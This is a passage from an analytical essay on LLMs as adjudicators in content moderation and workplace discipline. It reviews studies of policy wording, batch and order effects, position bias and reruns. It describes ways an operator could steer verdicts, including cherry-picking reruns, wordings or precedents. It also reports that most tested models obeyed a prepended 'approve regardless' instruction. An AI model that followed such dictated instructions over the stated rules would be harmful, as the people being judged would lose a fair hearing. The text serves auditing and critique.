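| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 16 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 15 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 14 | 31 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 3 | 0 |

The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published rates, which fit a set of 24 unsafe posts rather than the full 27. Majumdar and colleagues emphasise that the best model's F1 was nearly three times Bluesky's. The models clearly caught more unsafe posts than Bluesky did, but the size of their lead is less certain. Singh and colleagues report that Bluesky caught six of 27 unsafe posts in what appears to be the same sample, which would put its F1 at about 0.36.

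F1 also doesn't show how often a model wrongly flags posts, which matters to the people who wrote them. Among randomly chosen posts, the annotators agreed with every label Bluesky had applied, but Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 13 in a thousand, and two-thirds of GPT-5.6's flags were wrong. Users wrote 1.41 billion posts in 2025, according to Bluesky's transparency report (2026), so at Gemini's rate roughly 18 million of them would be mislabeled.

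Bluesky misses so much because it relies on two very different processes. Software sends every image to Hive's classifier and applies fixed cut-offs to the scores, usually within seconds. People apply all the "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" labels, typically more than a week after posting, and they mostly look at reported posts. In the random sample, Singh and colleagues found that Bluesky had caught six of the ten unsafe posts of the kinds that software checks for and none of the other 17. Only about 3% of users reported anything in 2025, so whether a rude post gets a label depends heavily on whether its author has annoyed someone who files reports. Bluesky also warns of coordinated campaigns to report users for their viewpoints.

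A model that checked every post would not depend on complaints. Gemini 3.5 found 87% of the unsafe near-moderated posts, the ones Bluesky had missed, with a precision of 0.80. None of the four leading models flagged any posts from the verified organisations. Checking all 4,000 posts with Gemini 3.5 cost about $41, or about a cent a post. These results are good evidence that LLM adjudicators could make enforcement more even, at least on a platform willing to tolerate their false findings. But at that price, anyone could also check the last 100 posts of a person they dislike for about a dollar.

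Models built for safety work did worse. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect unsafe prompts and chatbot replies, flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations with its built-in rulebook. With Bluesky's policy in its prompt, it still flagged 4%, and its F1 on random posts rose from 0.14 to only 0.24. A general-purpose model from the same family scored 0.44.

### Why more policy meant fewer findings

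Majumdar and colleagues gave each model four versions of Bluesky's policy: the labels alone, the labels with the principles, the labels with the details, and all three together. The models flagged the most posts when given only the labels, at a rate far above the human one. Adding the details roughly halved that rate and improved F1 by up to 25%. Adding the principles also lowered flagging for most models, though some flagged slightly more posts with all three parts than with just the labels and details.

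This is probably because much of the added text narrows the rules. The bare definition of "rude" covers crude language and disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose". The details exempt harsh criticism with some substance and swearing that is only a figure of speech. For threats, they exempt exaggeration and dark humour. A model given only the definition has little basis for allowing a post full of swear words.

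This result is consistent with the formula for the chance of at least one breach, because the models chose from the same labels in every version. The researchers mostly added explanation rather than new offences, and they didn't test the policies of X, TikTok or Meta. Meta's 21,288 words could be mostly exceptions, mostly further prohibitions, or a mixture, so word count alone is a poor guide to how many people a policy catches.

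An operator who wants more findings can leave out the exceptions. A prompt containing only the label definitions still quotes the policy accurately, but the model finds about twice as many breaches. The accused person, who sees a verdict and a real line of policy, would have no way to tell that the exceptions were left out.

The operator can also influence verdicts through the choice of examples. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the principles and details with past decisions: ten posts that Bluesky had labelled under each heading, plus ten safe ones. With the most typical posts as examples, Gemini 3.5 and Gemma 4 did about as well as with the full policy, though more slowly and at greater cost. The researchers then used the past posts most similar to the one under review. Across ten models, the share of safe random posts wrongly flagged rose from 13.6% to 28.7%. Gemma 3, an older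 model, flagged 55% of all random posts. Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6% throughout.

The mix of examples probably explains much of this. The safe ones all came from verified organisations and included none of the coarse jokes that Bluesky had let pass, so a coarse joke by an ordinary user would have resembled only the punished posts. An employer who gives a model past dismissals as precedents, without the similar cases in which nobody was dismissed, could well get the same effect.

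### Steady labels, shifting reasons

Software made arbitrary moderation decisions before LLM judges existed. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers, smaller language models trained to mark text as toxic or not. They trained the same classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting point of training and the order of the data. They kept the 35 versions that were about equally accurate. For 34% of the test texts, at least two versions gave opposite verdicts. That figure partly reflects the number of versions, since more versions make a disagreement more likely. An average pair disagreed on only 8.3% of the texts. In other datasets, the versions disagreed even about texts on which human annotators had been unanimous.

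Majumdar and colleagues looked most closely at Gemma 4, from Google, and Qwen3.5, from Alibaba, the two best models in ModerationBench that anyone can download. Although they come from different companies, the two models usually agreed. On moderated posts, their choices of label scored 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, and they agreed even more on the other three groups of posts. Each model was also consistent when the policy text changed. Gemma 4 gave 95% of random posts the same answer (flagged or not) under all four versions of the policy, and Qwen3.5 did so for 96%.

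These are good results, though the last two make the models look somewhat better than they are. Nearly all random posts are safe, so a model can flag half as many posts and still change its answer on only a few in a hundred. The researchers also used the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, and gave the models one post at a time. A platform that judges posts in batches may get less consistent answers.

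The models' reasons varied more than their labels. After each verdict on a moderated post, the researchers asked the model for a two- or three-sentence explanation and exact quotations from the policy. They told it to justify the conclusion without describing its reasoning or any alternatives. This procedure therefore doesn't show whether the quoted rule produced the verdict.

Gemma 4 left 50% of the 177 rules unquoted, and Qwen3.5 left 47%. Neither model quoted 71 of the rules (40%). Much of this is because the moderated posts were mostly sexual, violent or hostile, while many of the rules cover matters such as spam, copyright and banned users who return. Still, the unused rules remain available to anyone looking for one to apply, just as prosecutors can leave a statute unenforced until they want to charge a particular person.

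When the two models agreed on the label, they also quoted much the same rules. The rank correlation between their quotation counts for each rule was 0.82, where 1 means the same order of frequency. When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. A second measure, on which 0 means identical patterns of quotation, rose from 0.08 to 0.36. Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 diverged in the same way.

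The researchers read this as evidence that the models interpret the policy differently. That may be true, but some of the divergence was inevitable, because a model that has to justify calling a post "rude" will quote the definition of "rude", whatever led it to that label. The cases where one model answered "rude" and the other "safe" are more informative. In these cases, Gemma 4 tended to quote the definition and Qwen3.5 the exceptions, both of which are in the policy. For example, when a post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball, Gemma 4 labelled it a threat, while Qwen3.5 allowed it as political opinion.

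### An obscene post and two charges

In one two-sentence post, a user wrote that Christ could lick their "dirty asshole" and that the reader could too. Both models flagged the post as a violation, but under different rules.

Gemma 4 labelled the post intolerant. It described the post as an attack based on religion and quoted the principle against attacking "individuals or groups" for their religious affiliation. This reading is strained, because the post insults Christ without mentioning Christians, and the policy's details allow provocative commentary on ideas and reserve the label for attacks on people. Gemma 4's verdict follows only if an insult to a religion's central figure counts as an attack on its followers.

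Qwen3.5 labelled the post rude because it was sexually crude and had no constructive purpose. That label fits more easily, but it is also uncertain, because the details exempt crude language that doesn't attack a specific person or group, and nobody can tell who "you" was without the rest of the conversation.

The choice of charge affects both how Bluesky treats the post and what its author has to argue. By default, Bluesky hides a rude post but only covers an intolerant one with a warning, even though intolerance sounds like the more serious charge. The author could answer Gemma 4's charge of intolerance by arguing that blasphemy is not discrimination, but that would not answer Qwen3.5's charge of rudeness. An operator with access to both models who lost an appeal on the first charge could then bring the second, and could quote the policy in support of either.

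Majumdar and colleagues tried to establish which model judged better when the two disagreed. For every post that Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 labeled differently, two of the researchers separately chose which model had made the better decision and which had given the better policy support. They could answer Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, both or neither. For the post about Christ, one researcher chose both models on each question, while the other chose Gemma 4. Across all these posts, their kappa was 0.27 for the decision and 0.25 for the policy support, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

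The two figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.81 for safe and unsafe posts, because they cover only hard cases, by design. Some kinds of dispute were also easier to judge than others. When Gemma 4 called a post sexual and Qwen3.5 called it porn, the annotators preferred Gemma 4's decision 89% of the time. When one model answered "rude" and the other "safe", the annotators agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. They agreed on the better policy support in 60%, so it was apparently easier to judge which answer was better argued than which was right.

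That is a problem for anyone who reviews an adjudicator's rationale. Platforms often have to explain removals to their users (EU law requires it), and an appeal may come down to one person reading the rationale and deciding whether the rule fits. The researchers knew the policy well and had two competing rationales to compare, yet they still mostly failed to agree. An ordinary reviewer sees only one rationale, and another reviewer might disagree that it is well supported, so one reviewer's approval adds little. Approval is an even weaker check on pretext, because someone who chose the target first will naturally pick a rule that fits.

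### Model judges and OpenAI's rulebook

The same difficulty arises when companies use models to judge other models. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long document setting out how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the whole document to three leading models of the time and asked each whether replies by OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1% of 5,000 replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 in 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of replies. If each judge had flagged replies at random at its own rate, pairs would have agreed on about half. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two judges, was 0.42.

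The researchers wrote the requests to make two values conflict, so ordinary requests would presumably produce fewer disagreements between the judges. The disagreements went in both directions. One user asked for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied it. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established science broke the rule on factual accuracy, while o3 found no falsehood and passed it. When another reply explained how a bank might assess a loan, o3 faulted it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, and Claude 4 Sonnet passed it. Someone with a particular outcome in mind would therefore do better to choose a judge for each case than to use the strictest one throughout.

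The rule for combining the judges' verdicts matters even more. Zhang and colleagues counted the requests to which all five of the OpenAI models they tested gave a faulty reply. Among the requests that divided those models most, the share was 9.7% when a reply counted as faulty only if a majority of judges objected to it. With the same replies, it was 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough.

Some of these failures may have been unavoidable. The Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricts help that could cause harm. The researchers argue that for some requests, answering breaks the second rule and refusing breaks the first. A rulebook can therefore make people break the rules by contradicting itself, as well as by having too many rules or vague ones. Contradiction is the worst of the three for the person being judged, because even someone careful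 cannot comply. Such cases seem to be uncommon, though, since all five models failed on only 1.1% of a random sample of the researchers' requests.

### How many accounts have broken a rule?

An enforcer can punish anyone they choose only if nearly everyone has broken a rule. The annotators found 97.3% of random Bluesky posts safe, so an enforcer who had to judge someone on one post chosen at random would usually find no violation.

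If each post has a 2.7% chance of a breach and breaches are independent, an account with 100 posts has about a 94% chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.973^100). The 2.7% estimate is imprecise because it rests on 27 posts. If the true rate were 2%, the chance would be 87%, and at 4% it would be 98%.

The true figure is probably well below 94%, because unsafe posts are concentrated among certain users. People who post pornography or insult strangers tend to do it regularly. A random sample of posts also over-represents people who post a lot, so 2.7% is a better estimate for posts than for people.

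Nobody seems to have published the share of Bluesky accounts with at least one violation, but there are figures for Reddit. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 18 months of Reddit comments that other researchers had scored with an automated toxicity classifier. It found that 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment, while the Americans surveyed for the paper guessed about 41%.

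The Reddit figure probably understates the risk for a 100-post account, though. The 3.1% of accounts with a toxic comment wrote a third of everything on the site, or nearly 600 comments each, compared with fewer than 40 for the average account without one. Many accounts may have no toxic comments partly because they had hardly posted. "Severely toxic" is also a narrower category than everything Bluesky labels. For a Bluesky account with 100 posts, the risk could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

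It also depends on where the enforcer sets the bar. The 3.1% is the share of accounts with at least one comment that, by the classifier's estimate, nine in ten people would find severely toxic. When Lee and colleagues lowered the bar to eight in ten, the share rose to 13.9%. At five in ten it was 33.1%, more than ten times the original figure, with the same comments. Fox set a similarly low bar for the humanities grants with the words "relate at all".

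False positives raise the share further. Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the safe random posts. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one post in about three quarters of accounts with 100 posts and no violations. GPT-5.6 would do so in 96%. Both estimates are too high, because errors also cluster.

On Bluesky, a single finding that a post broke the rules usually has minor consequences for its author. Bluesky applied about 295,000 "rude" labels in 2025 but made only 32,000 removals under its rules on respectful discourse. Since November 2025, it has given warnings or short suspensions for minor violations, longer suspensions as violations add up, and permanent removal for the most serious violations. This protects people who slip once, but less so someone whose critics report every post, because moderators will find more of that person's violations than of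 anyone else's.

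## Moderation verdicts that change with order and batch

ModerationBench tested its models on one Bluesky post at a time. That is expensive for an operator with millions of posts, because every request repeats the policy and the operator pays for every word. Putting 25 posts in one prompt and asking for 25 verdicts spreads the cost. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) tested batching with eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets that people had already classified. Batches of 25 to 100 cut costs by more than 80%, and six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

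That is good enough for a researcher who wants to know what share of tweets take a certain view. But the person who wrote one of those tweets has reason to worry that its verdict depends on the other tweets in the prompt. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested this and found that it often does.

### The same comment in a different batch

Xie and Alanwar set three tasks of 2,000 items each. In the harm task, models rated social media comments on a five-level scale, and a comment counted as harmful if it was rated at the level of personal insults or above. In the grading task, they marked students' short science answers as incorrect, partly correct or correct. In the star task, they estimated how many stars a customer had given from the text of the review, and the decision was whether the rating was at least four stars. Each model judged every item alone and then in batches of 25,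 with the items randomly divided into batches in three different ways. The models always chose the most likely next piece of text, so randomness in generation had almost no effect on their replies.

Any edit to a prompt can change a few verdicts, so the researchers also made trivial edits as controls. They renamed the keys that identified the items (m0 instead of c0) and reworded the instruction. They also ran the same prompts one by one, to check for the effect of tiny numerical differences when a computer processes many prompts together. The table shows the share of decisions that changed with a new random batch, next to the share that changed under the most disruptive control. The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, is a rough measure of its size.

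| Task | New batch, 4–9 billion parameters | Largest control | New batch, 14–32 billion parameters | Largest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 13–16% | 4–7% | 8–15% | 3–6% |
| Grading | 11–22% | 4–8% | 6–11% | 2–5% |
| Stars | 3–4% | 1–2% | Not tested | Not tested |

On harm and grading, putting items in a new batch changed about one decision in seven for the five smaller models and one in ten for the four larger ones. Star ratings changed much less often, probably because most reviews make clear whether the customer was happy. Decisions about rudeness or harassment are closer to the harm task than to star ratings.

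One student answered a biology question with "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which the human grader marked correct. Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models, also marked it correct when given the answer alone. In three random batches, it gave "partial" twice and "correct" once. In one of the "partial" batches, it assigned that verdict a probability of nearly 100%, and neither renaming the keys nor rewording the instruction changed the verdict. The student would not have known that the mark depended on which other answers the school put in the prompt and in what order.

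Xie and Alanwar call a grader separable if its verdict on an item doesn't depend on the item's position or on what else is in the prompt. Nothing built into ordinary LLMs guarantees this. They write their verdicts in sequence, so when a model judges the twelfth comment in a batch of 25, it has already read all 25 and judged eleven.

### What a flip rate measures

Suppose that an item has a probability p of being found in breach when it lands in a random batch. Two independent batches disagree about it if one finds a breach and the other doesn't, which can happen in two ways:

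chance of a flip = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.3, the chance of a flip is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. It peaks at 50% when p is 0.5 and falls to about 4% when p is 0.02. The flip rate for a collection is the average of these chances, and it is zero only if each item gets the same verdict every time.

An average flip rate of 15% could mean that every item has about an 8% chance of an unusual verdict, or that 30% of items have an even chance of either verdict and the rest never change. In Xie and Alanwar's data, the instability is fairly widespread. Over six batches, between 24.5% and 49.9% of harm and grading items received both verdicts at least once, depending on the model and task. An operator could not avoid the problem by trusting only confident verdicts, because items that a model judged confidently on their own still flipped between batches 6% to 21% of the time.

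### Order, slot and membership

A comment's slot is its position in the batch, such as twelfth. Its membership is the set of 24 other comments in the prompt, and its order is the sequence in which those 24 appear. The researchers separated the effects of slot, membership and order by changing some and holding the others fixed. In two tests they kept the comment in its slot and either shuffled or replaced its neighbours, and in a third they shuffled the whole batch.

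Among the smaller models, order accounted for 62% to 80% of the flips on harm and grading, slot for 5% to 17%, and membership for at most 14%. The rest came from slot and membership acting together, though this part was hard to measure precisely. Shuffling the neighbours changed 4% of decisions on items in the first slot, compared with 10% to 12% in the other slots the researchers checked.

The first slot is different because the model has not yet written any other verdicts. To test how much earlier verdicts matter, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it judged a chosen item and edited what came before. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions on the chosen item, and replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%. Replacing both changed 9% to 22%, so the two effects overlap. Some of these changes may occur because verdicts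 that don't fit the texts confuse the model. Still, lowering the earlier verdicts by one level changed up to 54% of decisions, which suggests that how leniently or harshly a model judges one person can affect how it judges the next.

A platform could sort every batch by time of posting and get the same verdict each time it reran the batch, but that verdict would still depend on who else posted that minute. This dependence also makes comparators harder to use. Two people who wrote the same comment may get different verdicts because they were in different batches, and the difference looks exactly like favouritism.

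### How accuracy stays level while verdicts move

Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy with AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen harmful comment above a harmless one. For the five smaller models, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 on harm and grading, which most operators would accept.

A model's accuracy can stay the same while many of its verdicts change. Suppose it misjudges 300 of 1,000 comments in one run, and 300 again when the same comments are batched differently. If 225 of the errors are the same, 75 comments are misjudged only in the first run and another 75 only in the second. Accuracy is 70% both times, but 150 verdicts change. With these error rates, the number of changed verdicts could be anywhere from 0 to 600.

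Even small shifts in the model's underlying score flip many decisions, because some items always lie close to the threshold. In a statistical model that Xie and Alanwar fitted to their results, the flip rate grows with the square root of the variance that the batch adds to the scores. If half the items lie on each side of the threshold, a batch effect that makes up 1% of the variance changes 4.5% of decisions, and one that makes up 10% changes 14.4%.

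Batching can also change how strict a model is. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments in the harm task when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches, while its AUROC slightly improved. In an earlier run on comments that annotators said were aimed at a race, Gemma-4 flagged 58% individually and 35% in batches, whereas GLM-4, another small model, went from 49% to 55%. An operator who validated Gemma-4 only on AUROC could switch to batches to save money and, without noticing, stop flagging a large share of racist comments.

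Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had models decide which research papers were relevant to a review, either one at a time or in batches of 20. On one review of 2,048 papers, batching raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 0.37 to 0.46, even though it made 85 decisions worse and improved only 29. The score gives more weight to finding relevant papers than to excluding irrelevant ones, which is sensible in a literature search, but in a disciplinary process most of the 85 worse decisions would be false accusations.

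Pipal and colleagues argue that the error from batching is smaller than the disagreement between human coders. That is a fair defence when the errors roughly cancel out in a total, but it doesn't help someone whose verdict changed.

### Majority votes and their limits

A platform could judge each batch several times in different orders and take the majority verdict. Xie and Alanwar tried this with the five smaller models. With three orders, 71% to 76% of the flips between two sets of batches remained. Using nine orders reduced that to 52% to 60% but cost nine times as much as judging each batch once.

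Voting works well for items that lean clearly one way but does little for items near an even split, where verdicts are least consistent. If each verdict has a 30% chance of finding a breach, a majority of nine independent verdicts finds one only about 10% of the time. At 45%, the majority still finds one 38% of the time, and two such majorities disagree in 47% of cases, barely less than the 49.5% for two single verdicts. Voting across reorderings of a batch also can't remove the effect of which items are in it, because the same 25 items stay together.

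Voting over entirely new batches does remove it, but the result may still differ from the verdict on the item alone. When every item was judged in fifteen random batches, the verdict from a single batch differed from the solo verdict on an average of 16.0% of harm and grading items, and the majority verdict across all fifteen differed on 12.6%. So most of the disagreement is a systematic effect of judging items in batches, which voting can't average away.

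The solo verdict isn't always more accurate, though. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the solo verdict differed from the majority verdict across fifteen batches, the majority matched the human label more often. The better argument for judging items alone is that each person's verdict then depends only on their own conduct and the policy.

### The price of one item per prompt

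Judging items separately used to mean paying full price for the policy each time. Many providers now store the opening part of a prompt and charge much less for it when a later prompt begins with the same text. Xie and Alanwar cite a tenth of the usual price or less for Anthropic's models and OpenAI's recent ones. Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words, or roughly 4,000 tokens, the units of text providers use to measure prompts. If posts average 50 tokens, the cost per post is as follows, ignoring the model's replies and the one-time cost of storing the policy.

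| Method | Full-price tokens per post |
|---|---|
| One post per prompt, nothing stored | 4,050 |
| One post per prompt, stored policy | 450 |
| 25 posts per prompt, nothing stored | 210 |
| 25 posts per prompt, stored policy | 66 |

Storing the policy removes most of the extra cost, but judging items one at a time is still about seven times as expensive as the cheapest option. That gap nearly disappears for an operator who runs a model on its own machines, because reusing stored text costs almost nothing. Small batches are a poor compromise, since even with five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from the solo verdicts.

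Judging one item per prompt eliminates the effects of item order, position in the batch and which other items are included. Verdicts can still vary between runs and with the wording of the instruction. Separate prompts cost seven times as much, which may be expensive for a platform that removes millions of posts, even though each judgment costs very little. An employer deciding whether to dismiss someone can't use that cost to justify batching.

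### Evidence from larger and commercial models

Xie and Alanwar mainly tested small models that anyone can download. Using a larger model doesn't clearly solve the problem, since Qwen3-32B changed about as many harm decisions between batches as Qwen3-8B. The strongest commercial models could behave differently, but nobody seems to have published the same test on them.

The nearest evidence is mixed. In earlier work on Chinese video comments, Xie and Alanwar found that a closed moderation model changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions on two datasets when it judged 16 comments per request instead of one. Rerunning identical batches changed less than 2%. Hida and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini changed 1.3% to 14.0% of its decisions when it judged items in batches, depending on the review, and Llama 3.3 70B changed 5.6% to 26.7%. But they didn't rerun identical prompts to measure chance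 variation. Pipal and colleagues report that OpenAI doesn't let users turn off the randomness in GPT-5-mini, so some of that model's changes may be due to chance rather than batching.

*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) reports a related problem in models that score documents so a search system can keep the best ones. Five scorers with almost equal ranking quality kept noticeably different sets of documents when the researchers reordered the candidates. The overlap was only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 means identical sets. None of the prompt changes solved this. Training a model to give the same score in every order helped, but only people who can retrain the model can do this.

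### Position bias between two sides

Even a prompt about a single case can contain an order, for example when it gives a complaint and then the reply. Most of the evidence on order effects comes from LLM judges that compare two chatbot answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which swapping the answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts.

Newer models change their verdicts less often when the order is swapped. Norman and colleagues tested order swaps on 16 judges in spring 2026 and found a median flip rate of 9% on one set of comparisons and 17% on a harder one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the leading models at the time, flipped less often on the harder set than on the easier one. The researchers also found that a very repeatable judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable, with almost perfectly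 consistent verdicts when they reran the same prompts (0.992 out of 1), but one position's win rate was about 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected without bias.

A model that shows little order bias on one task may show more on another. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a bias of only about four points in Norman and colleagues' test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a much stronger one when the same model compared summaries. In 908 comparisons, its choice changed when the order of the summaries was swapped. It picked whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of those comparisons, and whichever came first in only one.

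Legal disputes are closer to an adjudicator's work. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeal cases on which real judges had split. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it changed the winner in 16% or 18% of trials, depending on how much reasoning the model could do first. Some of these changes reflect ordinary inconsistency. Given no arguments, Claude returned its usual answer 95% to 97% of the time, so by the formula above, two runs would disagree in up to about 6% to 10% of cases. Order appears to account for much of the rest, though rerunning the cases with the arguments in their original order would have been a better control.

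When a question has a clear answer, the order of the options has little effect on good models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options on a law school entrance test changed 0.5% to 6.2% of the leading models' answers, against 25% to 30% for small models. A model that gets 98% of the questions right in both orders can't change many answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) also found a link between accuracy and stability. When swapping two answers changed a judge's verdict, its original verdict matched the reference only 47% to 51% of the time, against 60% to 69% when the verdict held. Swapping the answers is therefore an easy way to find cases that need human review.

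It is less obvious what to do with a case that fails the test. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), judging in both orders and treating conflicts as ties improved one model's accuracy by 4.7 points. The same method lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points on a set of deliberately misleading but clear-cut comparisons, because it discarded correct verdicts. In a disciplinary case, a tie should presumably favour the accused, but an operator who sets the tie rule after seeing the votes can choose the outcome.

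### Rerunning until the model finds a breach

The variation described so far is accidental, but an operator can exploit it by running the same file repeatedly, in new orders or batches, and keeping the verdict it wants. If each run independently has probability p of returning a breach finding, the chance of at least one such finding in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for breaking at least one of N rules.

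| Chance of a breach finding in one run | 3 runs | 6 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 11% | 18% | 33% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 66% | 88% | 97% | Over 99% |

The manager can use the same method to clear a friend. Suppose a critic and a friend of the manager have identical files, and each run has a 30% chance of finding a breach. With up to five runs per file, the manager has an 83% chance of getting at least one finding against the critic and a 99.8% chance of getting at least one clean verdict for the friend. Every verdict the manager shows is a genuine output of the model under the real policy.

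This doesn't work on every file. For half to three quarters of the items in Xie and Alanwar's harm and grading tasks, the verdict was the same in all six batches. Reruns of one batch in new orders also aren't fully independent, since the same items stay together, so the table somewhat overstates what reordering can achieve. An operator might do better than chance by choosing which other items go in the batch. Llama tended to include more papers in batches when few were relevant and fewer when about half were, and Hida and colleagues suggest that it may drift towards including a middling share. If so, it would be more likely to flag a mildly rude message placed among 19 harmless ones. However, their data included only one review with a high share of relevant papers, and none of these studies tested choosing the other items in misconduct cases.

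Turning down a model's randomness makes a plain rerun less likely to change the verdict, but it didn't rule out changes in older models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found that leading models of the time sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again at the most repeatable setting.

A model that always repeats its verdict may still depend on how the prompt is written. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, compared 48 wordings of the same instruction, with the candidate answers in both orders. At an ordinary setting, two identical calls to Qwen3.6-27B disagreed about 35% of the time. At the most repeatable setting they disagreed less than 1% of the time, but the estimated effect of the wording rose almost fivefold. A wording that had slightly favoured one answer now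 produced that answer nearly every time. The model's preference for a position also grew stronger. An operator could try several wordings and orders, choose the one whose verdict it prefers, and then show an auditor that the system always gives the same answer.

An auditor who reruns a single file and gets a different verdict can't tell whether the operator cheated, because verdicts can also change between runs when the operator is honest. Rerunning many files would be more informative, provided the auditor knows how many the operator submitted. Suppose an operator reports breaches in 20 files, and reruns find a breach only 10% of the time. Chance would produce about 20 findings if the operator ran 200 similar files once each, but only about two if it honestly ran just those 20 once. The auditor therefore needs a log of every run, including those that found nothing, and the operator has to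 set the order, the wording and the number of runs before seeing any verdicts.

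## How the wording of a case or question moves the ruling

An operator who reruns a file relies on chance to get the verdict it wants. It can also change the verdict more directly, by changing how the prompt describes the case, words the question or lists the permitted answers. How much such changes matter seems to depend on what is changed and how clear the rule is. In some experiments, emotional appeals that would sway many people did not affect the models' answers, while in others a trivial rewording changed a large share of them.

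### Hard-luck stories and clear rules

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, wrote nine cases in which an official applies a stated rule to a grade appeal, a loan application or an emergency patient. Each case had one right answer. In one, a lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the lender should refuse. The researchers then added a passage irrelevant to the rule, either a vivid account of hardship and danger or an equally long text about something like a botanical garden. In a third version, they raised the applicant's score to 700 to check that the models would change their answer when a relevant fact changed.

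Each prompt ran 20 times on eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several smaller ones that anyone can download. The emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −1.7 to +1.4. The most harrowing stories had no more effect than the mildest. Answers differed between the emotional and neutral versions in 2.9% of matched pairs, and slightly more of those changes hurt the applicant than helped.

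To compare this with people, Chun and Elkins use Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two percentages. A rise from 50% to 65% is an h of about 0.3, and a rise from 50% to 86% is about 0.8. They report 0.003 for the models and 0.3 to 0.8 for people in earlier research, roughly a hundredfold difference. The comparison is loose, because no people judged these nine cases. Some of the human studies also tested a different effect, that of describing the same odds as a gain or a loss, which models handle much less well. The closest human evidence is a review of 48 studies of jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence, which found an effect of about 0.30 to 0.45, still far larger than the models' figure.

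Removing the prompts' instruction to ignore the stories made little difference. In a separate test, the researchers deleted the rules that declared hardship irrelevant and put the story among the facts of the case. Approvals rose by 2.4 points, with a margin from −1.1 to +5.8, so a small effect is possible.

They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write manipulative stories, which raised approvals by only 0.6 points. Oddly, the paper lists a flip rate of 43% here. A third of the cases should end in approval, so comparing answers to unrelated cases would give a flip rate of about 44% (2 × 1/3 × 2/3). The 43% may therefore come from mismatched pairs, but it needs an explanation.

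The bigger limitation is that most of the cases were clear, while conduct policies rarely contain anything as definite as a credit score. Chun and Elkins also tried three vaguer cases. In one, which depended on whether someone had made "substantial progress", the story raised approvals by 8.2 points. The margin of error ran from −1.5 to +17.9, so this could be chance, but that case is more like a dispute about "respectful" behaviour than the mortgage case is.

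When the researchers changed the decisive evidence in two of the grade appeals, the models reached the new correct answer only 44% and 55% of the time, compared with at least 97% in the loan and medical cases. The stories may therefore have had little effect in those two appeals partly because the models overlooked details in general.

Ignoring a story can also be wrong. In an added set of immigration cases, accounts of torture did not affect whether the models ruled that an asylum claim had missed the deadline. That was correct under the rules in the prompt, but Chun and Elkins note that real immigration law has exceptions, and an extreme story may be evidence for one.

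### One sentence that reversed the decisions

Chun and Elkins also told the models what to decide, by putting an instruction to approve regardless at the start of the prompt, before the description of the official's role. Approvals rose from 33.8% to 84.8%. Seven of the eight models largely complied, and two, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, approved every case. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed. The approval rates exclude unusable replies, which rose from 5.5% to 27.2% because some models complied in the wrong format.

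A model that ignores an employee's plea for sympathy may still reach whatever verdict the manager dictates, because the employee describes the case but the manager, as the operator, writes the model's instructions. A dictated verdict is easy to spot, though, if someone else can read the prompt.

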